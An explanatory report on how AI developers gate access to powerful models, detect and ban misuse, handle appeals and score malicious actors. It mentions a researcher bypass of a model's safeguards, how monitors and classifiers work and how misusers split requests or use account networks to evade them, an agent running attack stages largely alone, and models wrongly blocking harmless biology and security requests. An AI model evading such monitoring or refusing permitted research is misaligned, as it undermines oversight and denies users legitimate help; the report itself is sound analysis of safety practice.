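OpenAI also makes the customer responsible for much of the policing. The terms call on the customer to set up channels for reporting misconduct, regularly review who has access, and name someone to watch for employees who might misuse their access. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, and a customer whose users break the terms may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim.

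Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI also has a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which Anthropic lists beside Mythos 5.2 in its benchmark results. Managed access also has advocates outside the companies. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out an approach for the nonprofit NTI.

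### The US government's part

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic said this forced it to take both down for everyone, according to Newsday (2026). Presumably the company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. Anthropic said the government was concerned because researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model discover and potentially exploit software flaws.

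The block lasted for weeks. Fable 5 then became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved. Around the same time, at the administration's request, OpenAI temporarily limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. President Trump had also signed an executive order that set up a framework to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, but developers may feel less free to decline after seeing the government force a competitor's model offline.

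Outsiders can't easily tell how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic later said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, so it evidently rated the bypass as less severe than that. With Fable 5.1, it allowed all users to look for software vulnerabilities, which was part of what the bypass had made possible. It still blocked writing exploits, which suggests that it considered exploits the greater danger.

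The government stayed involved after the block ended. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it could offer the model only to a set of US organisations, and said it was coordinating with the government to add others in the US and abroad. A foreign hospital could therefore have met all of Anthropic's own requirements and still not had access.

### Delays, wrong blocks and people left out

Verification can be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic approved under the earlier single-tier programme three hours after Claude had blocked them. It calls the block correct and speculates that early approvals depended on public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, conference talks or a security firm with customers. A talented beginner has none of these, and one fast approval is weak evidence of how long such a person would wait.

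Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record is. A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access can confirm that a flaw is real, but developing an exploit requires the higher tier. A freelancer could set up a company, but to qualify, it would need either a second tester and a year of registration or one of the stronger credentials.

Location also matters. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included among its reasons for turning organisations away their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel them to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible concerns about powerful attack tools, but a careful firm in a country with an intrusive government can't resolve them by submitting better documents. The certifications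 and paid plans may also be harder to afford in poorer countries, where organisations may have fewer security staff.

Anthropic says it wants to reach defenders "as widely as we responsibly can" and is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad. It has extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and can keep using the general models.

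Wrongly blocked requests affect far more people than the application process does. AI researchers reacted angrily when they learned that Fable 5 rerouted questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions had a fallback, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, but a virologist might run into one every day. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes access for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

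Anthropic told Axios in June that it expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline with testing, and they seem to have declined. Its August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, and Fable 5.1 reduced cyber interventions per session by about 60% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The 60% figure overstates the gain in accuracy, because part of the drop came from permitting vulnerability research that the old rules had blocked. Neither change helps professional biologists much, because Anthropic blocks their work on purpose.

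### Stolen logins and stored passports

Verified accounts are attractive to thieves because whoever controls one gets the looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore limits the number of users in the upper tiers and bars approved firms from letting clients prompt the model. Defense Access customers must currently replace their API keys, the codes that let software connect to Claude, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must stop using long-lived keys and adopt logins that resist phishing. Anthropic also said in an earlier safeguards report that it paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials.

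Some of these protections depend on the customer's honesty. Anthropic can make a key expire, but it relies on organisations to attest that they check their employees' backgrounds. On a Team plan, Defense Access also applies to every user, whatever their job.

Applicants also have to trust the developer with information about themselves. An independent researcher gives Anthropic an identity document and perhaps a selfie, and then a record of the flaws they are investigating. Anyone who stole both could learn who was working on which flaw. When Anthropic made 30-day retention mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Forrester warned companies that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had become related concerns.

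Anthropic offers larger customers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores prompts and responses on infrastructure the customer controls while automated monitoring continues. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This lets a customer such as a bank keep confidential data in-house, but a dishonest customer would be reviewing its own alerts.

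## How accounts are detected, reviewed, banned and restored

Most people who use Claude or ChatGPT never apply for verified access, and the developer judges them by what they do. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts.

### What triggers a flag

A flag marks a conversation or an account as a possible violation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) names four kinds of tool that the company uses to find violations:

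- Classifiers cover categories such as harassment and violence.
- Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, so they can probably handle cases that are too subtle for a simple classifier.
- Hash matching computes a short fingerprint of an uploaded file and looks for it in a database of known illegal material.
- Blocklists contain items that the service rejects or flags on sight. OpenAI doesn't specify what is on its lists.

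Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude trained or instructed to detect harm. Several can run at once while the user chats, each checking for one type. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models take in and produce, without using too much computing power or blocking too many harmless requests.

Hash matching, which can find only copies of files that someone has already identified, produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. A classifier that looks for new abuse images produced another 2,018. OpenAI uses both methods too. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI says that when its classifiers find a likely abuse image, it removes the image until a human moderator has checked it.

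Some flags come from people. Anthropic's investigators look for unusual spikes in an account's activity, compare their data with security firms' reports, and watch hacker forums. OpenAI has investigators who search for particular kinds of abuse, such as scams, and takes reports from the public through a web form.

The form may not be very effective. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested it in September 2025 with an account for an invented 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and eating disorders, then reported harmful content. According to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, OpenAI responded to only one of the reports. The test was small and concerned the chatbot's answers, and OpenAI may handle a tip about a dangerous user differently.

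### Why single messages mislead

A single message can mislead a reviewer. Someone who asks when a concert hall's doors open and where the exits are could be the parent of a nervous child or could be planning an attack. A thriller writer might ask how a character would smuggle a gun into a stadium, which looks alarming unless the reviewer also sees the eleven chapters above the question. OpenAI warns that some risks "only become clear over time", within a long conversation or across several. Some malicious users also split their work into harmless-looking requests so that no single one reveals the purpose.

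*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for such patterns. In one example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one click at a time can't distinguish the two, because the fraud consists of many clicks.

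Anthropic's system first condenses each exchange, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user wanted and what happened. Then it combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and references to typical exchanges. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read those exchanges and a random sample of the user's other prompts.

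Anthropic's staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original exchanges and found 96% accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. The second-stage reports are harder to check because they involve more inference. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable but give no figure.

The system also detected activity that nobody had instructed it to look for, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Those attempts probably came from Anthropic's testers, since the worst misuse by anyone else was a small amount of advertising spam. These results date from early 2025, when few people used Claude to operate a computer, so they are weak evidence about misuse today.

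Microsoft combines the two approaches in its cloud service for OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, classifiers rate the severity of harmful content, and a second component uses those ratings to look for recurring abuse.

Looking at one user's whole history still won't reveal a scheme that someone has spread across fifty accounts.

### Why most flags for rare dangers are false

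Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In an invented example, a service has 100 million users, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Its detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others.

| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Not dangerous | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |
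| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,989 | 99,899,011 |

Only 990 of the 100,989 flags, or about 1%, are correct, because 0.1% of the many harmless users is far more people than 99% of the few dangerous ones. If the service banned everyone the detector flagged, it would ban about 100 harmless people for each dangerous one.

Human review can fix much of this, but at ten minutes per flag, reviewing the flags in the example would keep about 100 people busy for a month. Reviewers would also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false flags, they would ban 1,000 harmless people, slightly more than the number of dangerous users the detector had caught. And reviewers who dismiss 99 flags out of 100 may dismiss a real one out of habit.

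Reviewers therefore need information that the detector didn't use, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. A second classifier that reads the same message would probably make many of the same mistakes, and might flag the thriller writer again.

A larger share of the same detector's flags would be right if the problem were common. If 5 million of the 100 million accounts were fake, it would flag 4.95 million fake accounts and 95,000 real ones, so 98% of its flags would be right. It makes sense for a developer to ban fake accounts automatically and have a person check any suspicion of planned violence. But automatic bans would still lock out those 95,000 real users, so the developer would need a good appeals process.

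### What reviewers decide

OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations by looking at the exchange itself, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI limits what they can see, for privacy reasons. Reviewers can dismiss the flag or give it low priority, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for more detailed review.

The thriller writer's flag should be dismissed. If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. It notifies the police if it believes someone poses an imminent and credible threat to others.

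Automated systems can make some enforcement decisions. According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, an automated system counted each account's violations, sent warnings and could close the account after repeated misuse, though the individual violations behind a closure were "typically" the result of manual review. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page, describes a more automated process in which accounts that crossed certain thresholds triggered automatic action, while people audited the classifiers and decided difficult cases.

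### From warnings to bans

Developers often respond to a flag without penalising the account. If one of Anthropic's classifiers detects that someone may be trying to write spam, the system can steer Claude's answer by adding to its instructions. In a few cases it can stop Claude from answering. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* objects that Anthropic can alter answers without notifying the user. Someone who gets a vague reply might think the model is bad at the task.

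According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually warns the user or blocks the answer, and limits bans to egregious behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company can also make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break the rules, and it removes the extra filters after a period with few or no violations. These mild measures suit uncertain flags because the thriller writer may lose only a paragraph to a mistaken block but could lose the whole manuscript to a mistaken ban.

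Both companies also send warnings. For businesses that use Claude through its programming interface, a warning depends on how much violating activity occurs across the whole account. The travel agency from the earlier example could get a warning because of what tourists typed into its booking assistant. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* doesn't specify whether the threshold is a number of violations or a share of all requests. The difference matters for a large business, which could reach a fixed number even if only a tiny share of its customers broke the rules.

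On a current help page, OpenAI distinguishes warnings from temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and tells users that discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself lead to a permanent closure. OpenAI considers the law, the severity of the violation and the user's record when choosing a penalty, according to its *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026). It may close an account after a single egregious violation, such as uploading child sexual abuse material.

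Anthropic gives three reasons for banning an account: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating the account in an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. The last two need not involve malicious use. For example, a student who signs up from an unsupported country to get help with calculus can lose their account.

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It doesn't explain how it links accounts, probably because the details would help people avoid detection. In earlier cases, the clues included a shared email address and similar activity. Clues like these can also implicate the wrong people, since colleagues may share a network, a payment card and a project.

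Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity, even if a member's own account is in good standing. Any affected member can ask for a review.

### Appeals and disputed bans

To appeal, a user banned by Anthropic must log in with the banned account and submit a form to the company's Safeguards team. In November 2026, Anthropic warned on its help page of long waits because of a recent launch. Banned users can delete their accounts and export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation.

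OpenAI puts an appeal link in the e-mail that announces the penalty. It asks users to explain their activity and to mention any sign that someone else got into the account, because that person may have committed the violation. Human agents reviewed these appeals in 2024, according to OpenAI's EU report. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process.

It's hard to write a good appeal without knowing the accusation. On 1 October 2026, users in Russia began to report that Anthropic had blocked their accounts. The company's e-mails referred to suspicious signals that pointed to a violation, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Those affected included Roman Maresov, head of e-commerce at the Russian technology company Yandex, and a user who had paid $200 a month for over a year.

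Later that month, people complained that they had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hadn't confirmed that nationality was the reason.

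Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so it may have applied its rules correctly to users there. The New Zealand case is more troubling, because a passport shows citizenship, while the published rule concerns location. But the subscriber might have opened the account while in Russia, or Anthropic might have had some other reason. None of the bans in these complaints has been proven to be a mistake.

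The best evidence of wrongful bans comes from Anthropic itself, which reversed 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026.

### Anthropic's ban figures

Anthropic (2025) published its ban figures for the second half of 2024 and has updated them every six months since. The percentages in this table are calculated from its rounded numbers.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
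|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The number of bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, to about 63,000 a day. To spend five minutes on each, Anthropic would need about 650 reviewers working eight hours a day with no days off, so software probably made most of these decisions.

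Anthropic (2026) doesn't break the total down by reason, so the cause of the jump is uncertain. Stricter enforcement of the rules on supported regions may be the cause. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a penalty. In the next report, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its terms of service and its region rules. But that change came one period before the jump, so it can't fully explain the jump unless enforcement grew much stricter afterwards.

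If Claude gained users, that must have contributed to the increase. But user growth alone would explain it only if Claude had about eight times as many users within six months and the same proportion broke the rules.

Automated sign-ups could have added millions of bans quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. About 500 networks of that size would explain the whole increase. People who open a new account after each ban are also counted more than once, so the 11.4 million accounts may belong to fewer people.

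The appeals are some evidence that fake accounts alone don't explain the rise in bans. People who create fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal each ban, so a large increase in fake accounts should have reduced the number of appeals per 100 bans, but that number hardly changed. Bans of real users may have risen as well, or the networks may also have automated their appeals.

Anthropic's new policy of penalising suspected violations can't explain the jump, because it took effect only in November 2026.

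### What an overturn rate measures

The share of successful appeals roughly tripled in the first half of 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, its reviewers may have become more lenient, or one faulty detector may have caused thousands of wrongful bans that the company then reversed together. Some of the appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

A low overturn rate wouldn't show that the bans were accurate, because the rate depends on who appeals and how carefully reviewers read the appeals. For example, a company might ban 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly. If only 100 people appeal, including 20 of the wrongly banned, and reviewers look at the same evidence as before, they might restore three accounts. The overturn rate would then be 3% of appeals, even though 20% of the bans were wrong.

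A company that rarely bans accounts by mistake could still have a high rate of overturned appeals. If 10 of its 1,000 bans were mistakes, and those 10 users appealed along with 10 who were correctly banned, a perfect review would overturn half of the appeals.

Anthropic's figures allow only a rough estimate of how many bans were wrong. The 42,000 reversals are about 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026. The true error rate is probably higher, because some wrongly banned people never appeal. If all bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, about 1.2 million accounts would have been wrongly banned. That is probably too high, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But reviewers reject some good appeals, so 1.2 million isn't a firm upper limit.

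To measure accuracy properly, a company could have independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. It would also need to sample accounts it hadn't flagged, because appeals don't cover violators who were never caught.

### Reports under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content and handle complaints. The reports must include error rates for automated moderation, according to the European Commission. A standard template now breaks the data down by type of content, country and month, and the first reports to use it were due at the end of February 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

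These reports are especially useful for studying OpenAI, because its *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide figures for government requests and child safety reports but none for bans or appeals. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, however, the company counts warnings as suspensions in its EU figures, so the number of suspensions is higher than the number of locked accounts. It also counts each action separately, so removing one image and closing the account that uploaded it are two actions.

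OpenAI also reports in its cover letter that it received no orders under the act from EU member states in 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information. All its moderation in the EU that year therefore began with its own checks or with reports from users and outside organisations.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai subject to the act, from May to December 2025. It includes web addresses that Anthropic's search provider blocked on Anthropic's behalf. The report can't be used to break down the worldwide ban figures, because those cover different months and activities. The next report should include the months when bans rose sharply, but it will have the same limits on scope.

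OpenAI's 2024 report has a section on accuracy and possible error rates, but it gives no error rate for account closures. It says that experts regularly check the work of OpenAI's human agents. It also says that a new moderation model scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test, but this relative improvement doesn't show how often either model was wrong.

Users of social media seem to win appeals much more often than users of Claude. Platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission. *DSA appeals* reports that in the second half of 2025, the largest platforms that disclosed outcomes at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved. TikTok, Meta and Google dominate those complaints, and the companies reported the figures themselves.

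This comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's bans are more accurate. Many of the platforms' decisions concern a single post or its visibility, and restoring a post carries less risk than restoring the account of a suspected hacker. The platforms may also remove more content by mistake, or take appeals more seriously.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will have to meet stricter requirements. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* gives January 2027 as the deadline for OpenAI to comply. OpenAI will then be audited yearly and have to report twice a year.

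An auditor could examine wrongful bans in a way outsiders can't, but since the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, the audits may concentrate on search results. Claude isn't subject to these extra rules. Anthropic's *Designated point of contact for users in the EU* reports user numbers well below the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

### What a ban achieves

A banned user can often open another account. Anthropic describes commercial services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," the company writes. Banning one account has little effect on a network of 20,000, so Anthropic has to find linked accounts and close many at once.

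Bans are more of a nuisance for a lone scammer, who may need a new email address and payment card. The scammer also loses old conversations unless Anthropic allows an export. Identity checks make returning harder, because a face is harder to replace than an email address. But they also burden honest users, and complaints from Russian passport holders suggest that passing the check doesn't guarantee that someone keeps their account.

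Banned users can also switch to another model. Dataconomy reports that OpenAI banned Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts used for phishing and malware. The users had also explored automating their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, so they may have had a replacement ready.

Anyone with suitable hardware can download some models, including DeepSeek's, and run them privately. The developer then has no account to ban and can't see the prompts. A user who switches from a closed model loses only the advantage that model had. This may be large for finding obscure software flaws, but it's probably small for phishing e-mails, which a weaker model can write well enough.

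Banning someone who is planning violence may do little to stop them, because they may not need a chatbot to carry out the plan. The ban also stops OpenAI from seeing what they write, unless they return under another name.

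## How developers score the risk of accounts and operations

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 could include both students learning calculus in unsupported countries and professional hackers. No team could investigate every case, so developers need a way to judge which ones matter most. They also need this for their public reports, whose readers want to know whether an operation was dangerous or a nuisance.

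Anthropic scores hackers from 0 to 100. OpenAI puts influence operations in one of six categories, depending on how far their content spread. The two ratings can't be converted into each other, because Anthropic's mostly measures what someone did with a model, while OpenAI's mostly measures what happened to an operation's posts.

### How the ARiES score works

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) to rate how dangerous an AI-assisted hacker is. The score is the sum of three parts.

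| Part | Points | What counts | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the actor, attempts to avoid detection | Claude grades the skill; the study names no grader for the rest |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can help with the requested harm, and which interface the actor uses | The study names no grader |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation | Safety classifiers and human investigators |

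"Vulnerability" here means how much harm an actor could get out of the AI service, rather than the usual meaning of a weakness in the victim's computers. The API and agentic coding tools such as Claude Code get the most points for interface because they can automate an attack, while someone who copies code out of a chat window has to do more of the work by hand.

Claude grades an actor's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools. The grade depends on how much expertise the work requires, how capable the operator seems, and whether the tools are custom-built or widely available.

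The total puts an actor in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical. The study's text doesn't give the cut-offs between them.

### Scoring an invented account

Suppose someone uses Claude Code to write a program that copies saved passwords from other people's browsers. The user hides their location and mentions plans to sell the passwords. Anthropic finds no victims. An analyst might score this invented account as follows. The points are also invented, because the study doesn't give the weight of each ingredient.

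| Part | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 21 of 35 | Clear intent and some concealment, but moderate skill |
| Vulnerability | 28 of 35 | Claude can write most of the program, and Claude Code can run and test it |
| Impact | 6 of 30 | The program could do harm, but there are no known victims |
| Total | 55 of 100 | |

If investigators later found the program on 2,000 computers, they might raise the impact to 24 and the total to 73, even though the user had asked Claude for nothing more. If the user had typed the same requests into the chat app, the vulnerability part might be 20 instead of 28, and the original total would be 47.

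Security teams traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact to score risk. As fractions of their maximums, the three parts of the first score are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, so their product is 0.096, or about 10 out of 100. If the impact were zero, the product would be zero, but the sum would still be 49.

Guru and colleagues chose to add the component scores because multiplying them would give zero whenever one component is zero. In their example, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread from computer to computer. Multiplication would score this case as zero because the beginner has no bad intent, but Anthropic would want to know that its model had produced the exploit. Multiplication would also give a score of zero to a criminal who has built working malware but not yet used it.

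The drawback is that a high score on one part can make up for a low score on another. A penetration tester who means no harm could still collect a fair number of points for being skilled, using Claude Code and asking for working exploits. Guru and colleagues intend the scores to measure how concerning a case is, not to predict whether an attack will succeed, so a score of 80 is not a probability of 80%.

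ARiES isn't a pure measure of uplift either, because it adds points for a hacker's skill, and a skilled hacker may need the model less than a beginner does.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American nonprofit MITRE, to describe what the accounts did. The catalogue has 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data. Under each tactic, it lists techniques for achieving that aim, such as phishing (T1566).

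Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from each summary and matched them to the catalogue. This yielded 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques.

Most of the actors used Claude to prepare attacks: 560 (67%) used it to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code so that security software would miss them. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

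Anthropic chose accounts that it knew enough about to map, so these percentages don't describe misuse of Claude in general. Someone who was blocked and banned after a first request for malware would leave little to analyse. The sample therefore probably leans towards persistent actors who got some help from Claude before Anthropic caught them.

The low figure for lateral movement is also hard to interpret. Attackers may prefer to do that work themselves or with another company's model, or Claude may refuse it more often.

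### Did attackers become more dangerous?

The share of actors who scored medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues conclude that more actors are using AI for cyber operations and that their actions carry higher risk.

The study can't support the claim about numbers because Anthropic selected the sample for its detail, and a sample chosen that way can't show whether the population it came from grew.

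The claim about risk has better support, but several things besides the attackers' behaviour could have raised the scores:

- Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. If Anthropic became better at finding serious attackers, the average score would rise even if the attackers hadn't changed.
- The vulnerability part depends on what the model can do, so the same request could earn more points after Anthropic released a more capable model.
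- If more of the later actors used Claude Code in place of the chat app, they would have earned more points for the interface.

The study's presentation also makes the change look larger. Between a third and just over half of the actors scored above the line between low and medium, so that line must run through the middle of the distribution, where many scores are close together. A small shift in scores can move many actors across it. If we assume the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, a rise of about six points in the average would account for the whole jump. In the invented example, switching from the chat app to Claude Code added eight points.

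The techniques changed much less than the scores. The median actor used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and the most common techniques stayed much the same. Activity shifted modestly towards work inside victims' networks. Observations of account discovery, in which an intruder looks for valid accounts to use, rose by 8.9%, while observations of phishing fell by 8.6%. This shift is better evidence of a change in behaviour than the tiers are, because it doesn't depend on how Anthropic assigns points, although better detection could have affected it too.

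The attackers Anthropic caught were probably doing somewhat more dangerous work by the end of the year, but the jump from 33% to 56% is a poor measure of how much more dangerous it was.

Anthropic is expanding its detection systems to catch the techniques that go with high ARiES scores. If this works, Anthropic will find more high-scoring actors next year, and the average score in later editions of the study could rise for that reason alone.

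### What goes with a high score

The average risk score across the 832 actors was 46.8. The 54 who used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4, and Guru and colleagues found that this technique predicted a high score better than any other they examined.

The scoring method probably produces part of this gap. An actor who is moving through a victim's network has already broken in, which should earn points for impact. Guru and colleagues also list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight in their scoring. The finding is still useful to investigators, since a request for help inside a stranger's network is a good reason to open a case, but anyone would have expected roughly the same result without a score.

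More surprisingly, an actor's technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the total score. Based on the squared correlations, skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score, and the number of techniques for about 7% of the variation in the total.

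The sample may understate both relationships. Anthropic had banned all these people for malicious activity and knew a lot about them, so the least capable users were probably missing. Similarly, height is a weak predictor of success among professional basketball players because short people rarely get into the league.

Claude's grades for skill could also be wrong. An expert's short instruction to a coding agent may look much like a beginner's, and the more work the agent does, the less the prompts reveal about the person. Random mistakes in grading would weaken the correlation further. The study doesn't report how often human experts agreed with Claude.

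Guru and colleagues checked how much the skill grades affected their ranking by removing skill from the score. The top six actors stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 actors had a correlation of 0.96, so the ranking doesn't depend much on the skill grades. It could still depend on other AI judgements, because the impact part of the score uses output from Anthropic's classifiers, which are versions of Claude.

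Breadth is easier to measure, but a long summary of a busy account tends to mention more techniques than a short one. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a poor measure of expertise.

The number of techniques an actor uses is also a poor guide to how dangerous the actor is. GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored actor that received the maximum risk score of 100, used 30 techniques, while several low-risk actors used more. Even without the score, GTG-1002's break-ins to government systems show that it was dangerous. It stood out because it had an AI agent carry out many stages of the attack largely on its own. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE.

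Guru and colleagues also conclude that the interface makes no difference to risk, because actors who used only the chat app, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable scores. This is their weakest conclusion. Actors get extra points for using the API or coding tools, so if the totals were equal, the chat users must have scored higher on everything else. Also, 80% of the actors used Claude Code, which leaves at most about 170 in the chat-only and API-only groups combined, so a real difference could easily go unnoticed.

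### The Breakout Scale

In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) proposed rating propaganda campaigns by whether their content spreads beyond where the operators first posted it. Even a skilful, well-funded campaign can reach nobody. Nimmo has since co-written OpenAI's threat reports, which use the scale.

| Category | How far the content spread | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | A Polish campaign that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and was over within hours |
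| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without reaching outsiders | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network whose posts drew reactions only from its own accounts |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | The Pizzagate conspiracy theory before the press covered it |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A fake website's story about Qatar that Reuters briefly reported |
| 5 | Celebrities or politicians | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
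| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or any call for violence | Russia's leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, which led the party's chair to resign |

Nimmo wanted a measure that investigators could use while an operation was still running. They can see whether a newspaper has picked up a story, but they can't poll the operation's audience before and after, and they often don't know what the operators hoped to achieve. Counts of views and likes can mislead because fake accounts inflate them.

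The scale therefore measures potential impact, so an operation can be in a high category even if it had little effect. In 2016 a Russian operation organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told one side to feel free to bring guns. Fewer than a dozen people joined that side, about 60 came to oppose them, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the operation in Category 6, because anyone who had discovered it beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent.

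### How OpenAI has used the scale

Most of the operations OpenAI has rated on the scale seem to have spread very little. None in its May 2024 report scored above Category 2, according to The Decoder. OpenAI gave the lowest rating, Category 1, to a campaign on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and OpenAI found no sign that the claims had spread beyond X. A Russian effort with its own website and supposed experts reached the lower end of Category 3, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*.

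Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category 5 rating, to a Russian operation that ran a front think tank in Latin America. Some press stories that matched one of the operation's fakes included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. That reaction may have earned the operation its rating, since Nimmo counts politicians as celebrities and includes hostile reactions as well as friendly ones.

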